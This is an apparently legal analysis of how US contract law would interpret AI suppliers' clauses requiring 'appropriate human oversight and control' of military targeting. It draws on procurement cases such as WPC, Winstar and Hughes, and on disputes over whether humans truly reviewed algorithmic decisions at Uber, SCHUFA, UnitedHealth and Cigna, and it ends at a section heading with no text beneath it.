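The best-known form of the rule against the drafter comes from *WPC Enterprises v. United States* (1963). The government had invited bids for generator sets, using specifications and drawings from an earlier manufacturer. According to LexPlug's *Wpc Enterprises, Incorporated v. The United States*, the written text described five components in general terms, while the drawings listed part numbers from particular companies. WPC thought it could use equivalent parts from other makers, but the government insisted on parts from the companies in the drawings. The Court of Claims found both readings reasonable and adopted WPC's, because the government had written the documents and could have made them clearer.

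The rule protects a contractor who was misled, so the contractor must have "actually and reasonably relied" on its own reading when it bid, as the Court of Claims restated the rule in *Randolph Engineering Company v. the United States* (1966). A reading that lawyers devise after the dispute begins does not qualify. The rule is still in use. Go Syfert's *Citation Lookup* lists decisions from 2023 and 2025 that cite *WPC* as authority.

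Lawyers call an ambiguity "latent" if a careful reader could miss it and "patent" if it is glaring. The Court of Claims' *Beacon Constr. Co. of Massachusetts v. The United States* (1963) shows why the difference matters. Beacon had agreed to build 275 homes in Presque Isle, Maine. One sentence in the specifications began with "Weatherstrips for entrance doors" but then required a tight seal on both doors and windows. On one drawing, a large red arrow led from the words "metal weatherstrips" to an ordinary window.

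Beacon put no strips on the windows. It pointed to a trade practice, followed even in Maine, of leaving them off where storm windows gave protection. After tenants complained of draughts, the government hired another firm to add the strips and withheld the cost, $16,144.81, from Beacon.

The court accepted that there was "something to be said for both sides" as a matter of interpretation, but Beacon lost. Its president had noticed the conflict at once, yet Beacon kept quiet and priced its bid on the cheaper reading. The contract required Beacon to submit discrepancies to the contracting officer, and the invitation to bid explained how to request an interpretation. Because Beacon should have asked, the court did not have to decide whether Beacon's account of trade practice was correct. The judges added that bidders have to raise only significant, obvious problems and need not remove every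 possible ambiguity.

### Words of discretion and words of hope

"Appropriate", "adequate", "reasonable" and "satisfactory" all leave room for judgement. A tribunal has to decide whose judgement counts and how closely to review it.

The best-known judicial comment on "appropriate" comes from *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court read the word in a statute very broadly, to include all the relevant factors. The Court still ruled against the EPA because the agency had decided that regulating power plants was "appropriate" without considering the cost. A board is not bound to read a contract the same way, but the reasoning applies fairly well to contracts. The department would have wide latitude to decide how much oversight a strike needed, but its position would be weaker if nobody had considered the question.

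Courts and boards review a decision even more narrowly if the contract expressly assigns it to an official. In *Burnside-Ott v. Dalton* (1997), a Navy contract let an official set the contractor's award fee, and the Federal Circuit limited review to whether he had used his discretion arbitrarily or capriciously. A clause requiring oversight "that the department considers appropriate" would likely receive the same limited review. If the clause said only "appropriate", the supplier would have some room to argue for an objective standard, under which the board would ask what a competent commander would have considered sufficient.

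"Satisfactory" raises the same choice. American courts generally prefer to test whether a reasonable person would be satisfied, where that is practicable, but the parties can agree that one side's honest opinion is enough. "Reasonable" is the most helpful of the four words to a supplier because it refers more clearly to an outside standard. McNulty applied it to the Army's implied duty to protect CiyaSoft's software, and a board can compare the measures an agency took with those a careful licensee would take.

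*Precision Pine* shows how a related word can favour the government. The Forest Service could cancel or change a timber contract if the contract's protection measures "prove inadequate". The company treated the listed measures as a guarantee of what the law would require, but Prost read the wording as a warning not to assume that the measures were adequate.

A clause that gives the government discretion also limits that discretion to the subject it names. In a dispute over Navy housing in Hawaii, the contract required government approval for "variations from contract requirements", which the Navy would consider "where advantageous to the Government". The trial court held that the builder therefore needed written approval for every design change. In *Metcalf Construction Company, Inc. v. United States*, Judge Taranto (2014) rejected that reading because the clause applied only to departures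 from contract requirements. A drafter can limit discretion in the same way by letting the department choose the method of review but requiring an officer to review each target.

Google's "should" is a weak word under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which defines "shall" as imperative but "should" as an expected course to follow unless it is inappropriate in the circumstances. The definition governs the regulation itself, and a board need not apply it to an agreement made outside the regulation, but contracting officers learn this usage. Under that definition, a promise that the department "should" provide "appropriate" oversight would let the department argue either that the oversight it provided was appropriate or that providing any was inappropriate on that occasion.

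A board might use "intended" to interpret a nearby duty, but the word is a poor basis for creating one. The government has also lost by relying on vague wording. In *Metcalf*, the Navy gave bidders a soil report "for preliminary information only" and later argued that the builder bore the risk of errors in it. Judge Taranto read the phrase to mean that the information might change, not that the builder would have to pay if the report proved wrong.

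### Good faith and its limits

A supplier with a weak clause may turn to the duty of good faith and fair dealing implied in every contract, which forbids each side from destroying the benefits the other reasonably expected. For example, the department might satisfy the words of an approval clause but make it worthless by ordering its officers to approve every target the model proposed.

*Metcalf* gives this argument some support. The Navy's report had rated the soil's potential to swell as "slight", but the builder's consultants found it "moderate to high". The resulting dispute delayed construction by about a year, and the two sides also disagreed about chemical contamination and inspections. The builder said the project cost it about $76 million, and the Navy paid less than $50 million. The trial court rejected most of the builder's claims because the builder had not shown that the Navy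 "specifically targeted" its rights under the contract. Taranto held that the law contains no such general requirement. A party can breach the implied duty without breaking any express term if its conduct is inconsistent with the contract's purpose and deprives the other side of the value both had contemplated. He sent the case back for a new decision under that standard.

The duty remains tied to the original bargain, however, as *Precision Pine* shows. In August 1995 a court ordered the Forest Service to halt logging in the region until it had consulted wildlife officials about the Mexican spotted owl. The contracts stayed suspended until December 1996. A trial court awarded the company $3,343,712, partly because the agency had drawn out the consultation. Prost reversed the decision for the thirteen of the fourteen contracts that allowed suspension to comply with a court order. The implied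 duty, she wrote, cannot "expand a party's contractual duties beyond those in the express contract". The remaining contract had no suspension clause, and the government admitted that halting work under it was a breach.

An agreement that allows all lawful uses and denies the supplier a veto resembles the thirteen contracts more than the fourteenth. The department would argue that the supplier had accepted the risk of disagreeing with commanders. It could also cite Taranto's explanation that the targeting test protects responsibilities an agency has independently of its contracts. Conducting a war is plainly one of those responsibilities. According to the National Law Review, the Federal Circuit applied the test again in *Century Exploration*, a month after *Metcalf*.

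Under a separate rule of evidence with a confusingly similar name, courts presume that officials act in good faith, and a party who alleges otherwise needs unusually strong proof. Am-Pro, which supplied guards to the State Department, wanted extra payment for the guards' breaks but dropped its claim in 1992. In 1998 it sought $3,832,695 and alleged that the contracting officer had forced it to withdraw the claim by threatening its contracts. Its evidence was a statement its president wrote six years after the events. At least twelve people had attended the meeting where he said the first threat was made, and nobody supported his account.

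In *Am-Pro Protective Agency, Inc. v. United States*, Judge Michel (2002) held that a supplier accusing an officer of dishonesty needs "clear and convincing" evidence, which must show that the accusation is highly probable. Most contract claims need only a preponderance of the evidence, which shows that the claim is more likely true than not. He linked the higher standard to allegations of fraud or similar wrongdoing. A supplier should therefore avoid accusing an officer of dishonesty if it can argue instead that the oversight fell short of the contract.

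The government may still try to treat the claim as an accusation of bad faith. In *Croman v. United States* (FindLaw), a company complained that the Forest Service had given false reasons for cancelling part of a competition, and the Federal Circuit demanded clear and convincing proof. Crowell & Moring's *Federal Circuit Extends 'Good Faith' Shield of Agencies* criticises the court for turning a challenge to the agency's reasons into a charge of bad faith. A supplier can overcome the presumption of good faith if the agency's documents are bad enough. Jackson Kelly's *Court Sanctions Agency for Falsifying Documents, but Allows It to Cancel Procurement* (2014) describes a case where the court found bad faith because the Environmental Protection Agency had manufactured an inaccurate, backdated document. Few suppliers will find evidence that clear, especially in classified files.

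### Arguing a case over "appropriate human oversight and control"

Suppose a contract says the department will not use a supplier's model in an attack without "appropriate human oversight and control". The words "will not" are firmer than Google's reported "should not". Suppose also that the supplier brings a claim over the strike on the thirty vehicles before a board, and has somehow obtained the records. They show that the officer approved the list in one minute without opening an image, and that the operator could follow only two of the eight drones.

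The supplier would first argue from the text. Tribunals try to give effect to every part of a contract, so "appropriate" must exclude something, and "control" must add something to "oversight". The supplier would say that an officer who has seen no images cannot oversee target selection in any ordinary sense, and that an operator cannot control six drones he is not following. Its experts would add that professional targeting staff check identifications and look again when vehicles move. If the board still found two reasonable readings, the supplier would ask it to reject the department's reading because the department drafted the clause. Finally, the supplier would argue that approval without review deprived it of the main benefit of the restriction.

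The department would answer that "appropriate" means suited to the circumstances, and that it is for commanders to judge those circumstances. It would point out that an officer with authority chose a defined group of enemy vehicles, and that an operator could have stopped the attack. It would add that the supplier knew how commanders approve target lists when it agreed to a flexible word. If the supplier wanted an officer to open each image, it could have written that into the contract, just as CiyaSoft could have limited its licence to one brigade.

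On these facts the supplier has a respectable argument, particularly about control during the flight. But the board would probably decide the case at the first step, by asking whether the department's judgement fell within the range that "appropriate" allows. That range is probably wide enough to cover the department's judgement unless there was almost no oversight. If the drones had attacked targets from a list that no person had seen, the supplier would have a much better case, because no reading of "human oversight" covers a process with no human in it.

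The rule that ambiguous terms are read against the drafter would probably not help the supplier. If the supplier's own lawyers helped to write the clause, it has no single drafter, and if they proposed the word "appropriate", the rule could work against the supplier. The supplier also has to show that it relied on the stricter meaning. A company that signed similar wording after Anthropic's dispute with the department became public could hardly claim that the ambiguity was hidden.

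*Beacon* does not fit perfectly, because the builder in that case had instructions to raise discrepancies and a negotiated AI agreement may contain no such instructions. The supplier might also prove that it asked for stricter wording and the department refused. That would show that the supplier had not stayed silent, but the board could take the refusal as evidence that the department never agreed to the stricter meaning. If the arguments then seemed evenly balanced, the supplier would lose, because the party bringing a claim must prove it. The department could also win on alternative grounds. In *MPE Business Forms* (1999), the Court of Federal Claims reviewed a board decision that had found the contract clear in the government's favour and added that any ambiguity was obvious anyway.

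Getting a written answer from the government before signing would help the supplier more than any of these rules. In *Metcalf*, a prospective bidder asked whether the government would amend the contract if the soil differed from its report. The government replied, "Yes, if there's a major disparity". Taranto relied on that exchange when he rejected the claim that the builder bore the risk. An AI supplier could likewise ask whether one approval may cover thirty vehicles and whether it lapses when they move, and have the answers made part of the contract.

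## Can a contract hold the government to today's law and policy?

Even if a supplier obtains firm wording, the department can change many of the policies that wording relies on, because it writes them. OpenAI believes its contract solves this problem. In the questions and answers it published with the deal, OpenAI wrote that the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today". The company argues that use of its systems must therefore meet today's standards even if those laws or policies change.

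The published wording probably does not hold the government to today's law and policy on human control of weapons, but better wording could partly do so. Although no contract can stop Congress from changing the law, a contract can adopt the text of a dated policy as its own standard, so that the government breaches the contract if it departs from that text.

### Fixed and moving references

A fixed reference means a law or policy as it stood on a stated date, while a moving reference includes any later changes. The table applies this distinction to two phrases from OpenAI's contract and two invented ones.

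| Contract wording | Which version applies | Effect if the department relaxes its policy |
|---|---|---|
| "for all lawful purposes" | The law at the time of use | The department may do more |
| "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Not stated, but probably the version at the time of use | The restriction covers fewer cases |
| "The department shall comply with Directive 3000.09, as amended" | The latest version | The duty becomes weaker |
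| "The department shall comply with Directive 3000.09 as issued on 25 January 2023" | The 2023 version | The duty stays the same |

Whether the reference is fixed or moving could decide a dispute over the thirty vehicles. The "specific target group" in the 2023 directive is narrow, such as a particular formation of tanks. Suppose a later version let an operator select every military vehicle in a district. Under a moving reference, the department would still be complying if the drones attacked vehicles that no officer had ever seen. A fixed reference would keep the narrower definition.

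A contract makes a policy binding only if it incorporates the document, which means making its text part of the agreement. Specifying the policy's date is not enough. As *Precision Pine* showed, a clause that mentions a law may only explain where something came from. The Federal Circuit had already set a demanding standard in two 2008 decisions. In *Northrop Grumman Information Technology*, it required language that clearly adopts the outside document, not just language that acknowledges its relevance. In *St. Christopher Associates*, a property owner relied on a federal housing handbook in a dispute over rent increases, and the court held that the handbook was not part of the owner's contract. An agency's internal policy is therefore a weak basis for a claim unless the contract expressly adopts it.

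### The case against OpenAI's reading

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argued that the company had misread its own contract. Their argument has four premises:

1. The contract permits "all lawful purposes", and its sentence on weapons forbids only what law or policy already forbids.
2. The dated reference to Directive 3000.09 describes the department's policy without making it a term of the contract.
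3. Courts decide whether a use is lawful by the law in force when the use takes place.
4. The government cannot contract away its power to change the law, so even an express promise to freeze the law might be unenforceable.

The first three premises concern OpenAI's wording. The fourth matters more to anyone writing a new clause because, if it is true, better wording will not help much.

The first premise is largely correct, for the reasons given earlier about the words "independently" and "requires". The second is less certain. The contract sentence opens with "Per DoD Directive 3000.09" and the directive's date, and provides that AI in these weapons "must undergo" rigorous testing. "Must" normally expresses a duty, and a tribunal tries to give every part of a contract some effect. The department could reply, citing *Precision Pine*, that "per" only identifies where the requirement comes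 from.

Even if OpenAI won that argument, it would have locked in only a duty to test weapons before deployment. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. A government lawyer would point out that the drafters dated one reference and could easily have dated the other.

Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, wrote on X that "we intended it to mean" the law at the time of signing. A private intention does not bind the other party, but records showing that the department shared it could help OpenAI if a board found the text ambiguous. OpenAI may also have stronger language in the unreleased part of the contract, as Howard and Versweyveld acknowledge.

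Their third premise reads "lawful" correctly, but the case they rely on most concerns a different problem. In that case, a railroad had given the Mottleys free passes for life in 1871 to settle their injury claims. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court refused to enforce the railroad's promise because keeping it had become illegal. If the department relaxes its policy on autonomous weapons, it can still legally keep a stricter promise, because an officer can approve each vehicle whether or not the policy requires it.

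Howard and Versweyveld also point to "freezing clauses", found mainly in international investment agreements, under which only the law in force at signing governs the deal. Such clauses would be unnecessary if an ordinary reference to a law already meant the law as it stood at signing. This is a fair point against OpenAI, whose published text contains no such clause. The experts Howard and Versweyveld consulted could not recall seeing one in a government purchase.

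The fourth premise goes too far. Several of the cases behind it concern state governments that banned or regulated something after granting a charter for it, such as a lottery in Mississippi or a brewery in Massachusetts. These cases show that a legislature can override an earlier permission, but they do not resolve whether the federal government must pay when it breaks a promise in a purchase contract.

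### When the government must pay for a change

One reason for doubt about freezing clauses is the sovereign acts doctrine, under which the government is not liable when a public and general act, such as a new statute, interferes with its contracts. The doctrine aims to put government contractors in the same position as companies with private customers, since those companies also have to accept changes in the law. In *Conner Bros. Construction v. Geren* (2008), the Federal Circuit applied it against a builder that the Army had shut out of a base after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Howard and Versweyveld cite the court's description of the doctrine as "inherent in every government contract".

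*United States v. Winstar* (1996) shows that the protection has limits. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators encouraged healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones. In return, they promised favourable accounting treatment that helped the buyers meet minimum capital requirements. Congress abolished that treatment in 1989, leaving several of the merged institutions short of capital. They sued, and the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the government was liable for breach of contract.

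Howard and Versweyveld are right that the new law applied to the institutions despite their contracts. They also recognise that the remaining question was whether the government owed damages, but they do not mention that the government was held liable.

Justice Souter's plurality opinion explains that Congress can change the law while the government remains liable for breaking its promise. A contract that shifts the risk of new legislation, he wrote, "does not strip the Government of its legislative sovereignty". Howard and Versweyveld quote the phrase as evidence against freezing clauses, but it supports a clause that requires compensation for a change. They also quote Justice Scalia's warning that governments do not ordinarily agree to limit their own powers, but he still voted to hold the government liable because the regulatory treatment was central to what the institutions had bargained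 for.

A fixed standard for human involvement would interfere less with sovereign power than the promises in *Winstar* did, because Directive 3000.09 is internal policy rather than an act of Congress. If a supplier sued over a revision to the directive, the department could still call the revision a public and general act, since it would cover every weapons programme. The supplier would answer that a customer cannot escape a promise by changing its own policy. That answer is reasonable, and a dispute over satellites gives it considerable support.

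### Hughes and the space shuttle

On 5 December 1985, NASA signed an agreement with the satellite company Hughes Communications Galaxy, promising to use its "best efforts" to launch ten Hughes satellites on space shuttles. According to CasebriefsCo's *Hughes Communications Galaxy, Inc. v. United States*, the promise ran until NASA had launched all ten or until 30 September 1994, whichever came first. NASA gave the company specific slots on its launch schedule.

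Less than eight weeks later, the shuttle *Challenger* exploded. NASA suspended flights until September 1988, but its new schedule still projected eight Hughes launches before the deadline. President Reagan then announced that NASA would no longer launch commercial satellites, and the next schedule included no Hughes launches.

The government had a strong sovereign acts defence because the new policy came from the president, was not aimed at Hughes, and followed a national disaster. The trial court accepted that the president's decision barred damages, but the Federal Circuit reversed that ruling in *Hughes Communications Galaxy, Inc. v. U.S.* (1993).

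According to LexPlug's *Hughes Communications Galaxy, Inc. v. The United States*, the outcome depended on how two clauses interacted. One incorporated a government policy dated 6 August 1982, while the other made the whole agreement subject to US law and policy in general. The court held that the first, more specific clause controlled. A later policy that prevented NASA from performing under that clause could therefore put the government in breach.

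NASA had made similar promises to other companies. On the day it decided *Hughes*, the Federal Circuit partly reversed a judgment in *American Satellite Company v. United States* (1993), which concerned an agreement identical in all relevant parts. It later revived a claim by the former Western Union over two more satellites in *New Valley Corporation v. United States*.

Hughes won on liability when the case returned to the trial court. After a trial on damages, the court awarded the company $102,680,625, and the Federal Circuit affirmed the award in 2001, almost sixteen years after the parties signed the contract. The award covered the higher cost of launching satellites on expendable rockets. Reagan's policy remained in force throughout, and no court ordered NASA to put the satellites back on the shuttle.

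Howard and Versweyveld do not discuss *Hughes*, although it is probably OpenAI's best precedent. Like the contract in *Hughes*, OpenAI's combines a dated policy with a general reference to applicable law. But the dated policy in Hughes's contract bore directly on the launches it was buying, whereas OpenAI's dated reference concerns testing. Hughes could also show what its alternative launches had cost, while an AI company might struggle to name any financial loss from a strike that an officer approved too quickly.

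### The order to revise Directive 3000.09

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The department had first issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in 2023, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. With annual reviews, more than one version of the directive could apply during even a two-year contract that uses a moving reference.

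Other relevant policy has already changed: the new targeting doctrine that Amoussou describes came about two months after OpenAI signed.

The 90 days ended on 3 September, and no revised directive appears to be public. Nearly three weeks later, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described revision as one of the fashionable remedies for slow weapons reviews and used the existing review process as its main example. The department may have issued a new version without publishing it. Trump also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, so some of the new rules may stay secret. A supplier whose contract refers only to "Department policy" could therefore depend on a text it cannot read.

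The public therefore does not know what the next version will require of human judgement. NSPM-11 gives few clues. It calls for AI systems that are "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. An operator who watches the drones and can stop them would seem to meet that definition, even if nobody approved the individual targets. NSPM-11 uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight" only when criticising America's competitors.

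Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a hurried revision would weaken the existing rule, and in a 12 June letter to Hegseth he asked about safeguards if the update "curtails the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgement" (Gallego, 2026). A department official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. But the 2023 text permits weapons that select their own targets, so the official was either using "in the loop" very loosely or describing practice rather than the rule.

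Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, was less concerned about the revision because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. He told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by passing a law that defines the human role in decisions about force.

A revision could also make the directive stricter or broader. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the AI-enabled kill chain, including the software that selects targets, as a weapon system in its own right. If the department adopted that approach, the directive might cover language models that propose targets, which it probably does not cover now. A proposal in Just Security would have the department specify how tightly an operator must define a target group. A supplier whose contract refers only to the 2023 text would not benefit from either change.

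Congress might tighten the rules too. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also require systems to allow manual control and to keep records of target selection data and logic. The department could not rewrite a statute as it can a directive, though it could still dispute what "appropriate" means.

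NSPM-11 also limits how a supplier can respond if the department relaxes its policy. Trump told agencies to use contract clauses or other means to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which the military depends. He also told them to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including subcontractors. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026) predicts that these principles will become contract requirements. A supplier that switched off its model in protest could therefore lose its government business. A promise of notice and payment would fit the memorandum better.

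### Copying the standard into the contract

The best protection is to write the standard itself into the contract, so the parties do not have to argue about which version of a policy applies. They should copy only the parts of the policy they want. Attaching the whole 2023 directive would also preserve the undefined word "appropriate" and the permission to attack groups of targets.

Suppose the parties agree that an officer must approve each vehicle. They could put that rule in an attachment, along with definitions of "officer" and "approve", and add a clause like this:

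> The department shall meet the standard in Attachment A whenever it uses the system to select or attack targets. Attachment A is part of this agreement and prevails over any general permission to use the system for lawful purposes. The standard does not change if the department adopts a less strict policy, but the department shall follow any later law or policy that is stricter. The department shall notify the supplier within ten days of any change in law or policy that affects the standard. If a new law prevents the department from meeting the standard, the supplier may end the agreement and the department shall pay the sum in Attachment B.

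The first two sentences contain the express promise that was missing in *Precision Pine*. With them, the supplier also need not argue, as Hughes did, that a specific clause controls a general one. The two sentences on later policy make the standard a minimum, so the supplier keeps the protection it negotiated and benefits if the rules become stricter.

The duty to notify matters because the department could revise a policy without announcing it. Congress already receives similar notice under the defence authorisation act for 2024, which requires the department to tell the defence committees about any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days. If the new policy is classified, the department could notify the supplier's security-cleared staff.

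The final sentence follows *Winstar*. It leaves Congress free to pass any law but makes the government pay for the change. It also sets the sum in advance so that the supplier doesn't have to prove a loss, as Hughes did, although a board might refuse to enforce a figure so high that it amounted to a penalty.

Even this clause lasts only as long as the agreement. If the department comes to dislike the standard, it can decline to renew the agreement, and under an ordinary procurement contract it can end it early for its own convenience.

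## How have courts decided whether a person really made the decision?

Suppose the contract contains that attachment, so an officer must approve each vehicle. After the strike, the department produces a log with an officer's name beside each of the thirty vehicles. The supplier could still argue that the software made the decision and the officer only signed it.

No court appears to have ruled on that argument in a military case, but civilian courts have faced it in disputes over dismissed drivers, refused loans and denied medical claims. In Europe, one court rejected a company's claim of human review because the company could not show that the review was more than a formality. Another treated a credit score as the real decision because lenders almost always followed it. Two American cases concern whether insurers broke promises that medical staff would decide claims. Those insurers' position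 is closer to a military supplier's, but neither case is known to have led to a finding on the facts.

The nearest military ruling came in August 2026, when Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic over the Pentagon's blacklisting, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains that the department may still reject Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere, but may not punish the company for refusing the department's terms. The ruling did not address whether a person made a decision, and the dispute did not depend on what a limit on weapons means. A separate, narrower Anthropic case was still pending in Washington's federal appeals court, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026).

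### Dismissed drivers and refused loans

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. A company might try to avoid this rule by adding a person who approves whatever the software proposes. European data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines they last revised in February 2018. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises the guidelines as requiring that human involvement be more than a token gesture and that the person have the authority and competence to change the decision.

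In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court applied that standard to Uber's dismissal of four drivers. Uber's software had flagged them for suspected fraud, and staff in Kraków then reviewed the cases. Uber could close an account only if two members of a specialist team agreed, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. In its internal protocols, Uber also instructed the reviewers to consider facts beyond the software's output, as BDK Advokati explains in *Uber judgment*. The court accepted that these rules, which were stricter than requiring a single officer's signature, amounted to meaningful human intervention.

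In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in the case of three of the drivers. It found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (translation from Fountain Court, 2023). Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the outcome or, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, what qualifications and knowledge they had. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which staff spoke to a blocked driver before making a final decision.

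The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, and the court thought the interview made real human intervention plausible.

The district court had relied on Uber's description of its procedure, but the appeal court wanted evidence that the procedure had made a difference. It found that Uber had not provided enough evidence, not that nobody had opened the files. Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", and stressed that the rulings covered only a few drivers in very specific circumstances. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court ruled that Uber had failed to comply and imposed a penalty of €584,000.

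Metikoš welcomes much of the outcome but criticises the court for limiting the drivers' right to an explanation to decisions that software makes alone. He points out that an algorithm can play a crucial role even when a person takes the final decision, and he prefers the Austrian data protection authority's broader reading. His criticism also applies to a contract that bans only fully autonomous weapons, since an officer can take part in an attack and still rely heavily on the model.

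In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled on that kind of reliance. A lender had refused a loan to a German woman, identified as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

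In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges did not accept that this put SCHUFA outside the rule. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". If a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the judges held, producing the score is itself an automated decision. They saw two problems with treating it as mere preparation:

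- Companies could get around the rule by dividing the work between them.
- The applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, because the agency would not count as the decision-maker and the lender generally would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that a score is not obviously a decision, and that the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. The judges did not examine what any loan officer had done with OQ's application.

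A supplier could use this reasoning if officers approved 99 of every 100 targets that its model proposed. But the department could fairly reply that an accurate model and careful officers would produce the same approval rate. The supplier would need other evidence that the officers were not checking the targets.

The concern about divided work applies more easily to military AI. When a model passes from developer to integrator to department, the officer may not be able to explain why it flagged a vehicle, and the developer may never learn that anyone attacked the vehicle.

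### Insurers that promised doctors

American insurance cases are closer to a supplier's claim because they depend on what a contract promised. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, patients and the estates of deceased patients are suing over Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of the public health insurance mainly for older Americans. The plan documents attributed claim decisions to "clinical services staff" and "physicians" and did not mention AI.

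The plaintiffs allege that an algorithm called nH Predict overrode doctors' judgement and cut off payment for care too early. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum bought the tool's developer, naviHealth, in 2020, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. Some plaintiffs say they had to pay up to $70,000 themselves. Citing a news article, the complaint also alleges that the company disciplined and fired employees who departed from the model's projections, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. Optum maintains that nH Predict only supports care and that qualified physicians make the decisions, as ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports.

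In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. He wrote that these depended on "whether UHC complied with its statement" about who would decide (quoted in Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025). He ruled only on whether the claims could proceed, not on whether the algorithm had decided anyone's case.

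The promise has helped the plaintiffs obtain evidence. UnitedHealth asked to split discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant material, and to begin with a narrower question about nH Predict, but the court refused. In March 2026 it ordered the company to disclose internal records on whether the tool was designed to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) attributes the court's approach to the contract, because the plaintiffs' allegations focused on whether the insurer had kept its promises. A supplier whose contract names the person who must decide would have a similar argument for access to the department's records.

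The case is far from a verdict. As of 18 September 2026, the docket kept by Georgetown Law listed no ruling on the merits or on whether the case can proceed as a class action. At a hearing on 1 September, the court let UnitedHealth amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

The court has therefore not reached the hardest question, which is whether a physician who signs a denial after reading only the model's projection has made the decision. UnitedHealth could say that the physician has, just as the department could say that an officer approved the vehicles. The plaintiffs would reply that the physician only passed on the software's decision. The words "made by physicians" don't clearly settle the dispute.

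*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in California in 2023, raises that question more directly. It followed a report by the news organisation ProPublica about PxDx, a system that compares the treatment on a bill with the diagnoses for which the insurer will pay. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. Cigna disputes this account and says PxDx is a simple tool that speeds up payment for routine treatment.

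In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to proceed, including a claim that Cigna had ignored plan terms reserving medical-necessity decisions for a medical director. At that stage, judges assume the alleged facts are true. No court appears to have decided whether the 1.2-second figure is accurate, or whether a signature given that quickly counts as a doctor's decision.

### Signs of a real decision

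The European guidance and the four cases suggest five signs that a person made the decision. The table applies them to the officer who approved thirty vehicles in a minute.

| Sign | Where it comes from | What a board might ask about the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to refuse | The European guidance requires it. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs allege that employees who departed from the model lost their jobs. | Could the officer remove a vehicle from the list without being punished for it? |
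| Competence | The guidance requires it. Uber did not show what its reviewers knew. | Could the officer recognise a missile launcher in drone video? |
| Access to the underlying evidence | Uber's protocols required reviewers to look beyond the software. Cigna's doctors allegedly did not open patients' files. | Did the officer see the images or only the model's list? |
| Time | The Cigna plaintiffs rely on the reported average of 1.2 seconds. | What could the officer check at two seconds per vehicle? |
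| Recorded reasons | Uber could not explain how its staff had influenced the outcome. | Does the log show why the officer agreed, or only a click? |

Authority and competence have the best support, because regulators wrote them into the guidance and the Amsterdam court asked about the reviewers' knowledge. Support for review time is much weaker, because none of these rulings sets a minimum and a trained officer may need only a few seconds to recognise a tank in a clear image. A very short review is most persuasive as evidence of another problem, such as that the officer could not have opened all thirty images in a minute.

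The rulings do not explicitly require written reasons either. But Uber had little else to offer as proof, and a department that kept only a log of clicks would have much the same problem proving that its officer exercised judgement.

The signs also have to occur together. An expert with all the images and an hour to study them does not make the decision if a superior has ordered that every target be approved. An officer who is free to refuse but sees only the model's list has no good basis for refusing.

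The interview with the fourth Uber driver suggests another sign that a person really made the decision, which is that the reviewer had information from outside the software. An officer cannot interview the people in a vehicle before attacking it, so the closest equivalent is a second source, such as a ground patrol's report or an intercepted message. The House bill's requirement to verify AI-generated targets without AI would provide such a source.

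### From civilian disputes to combat

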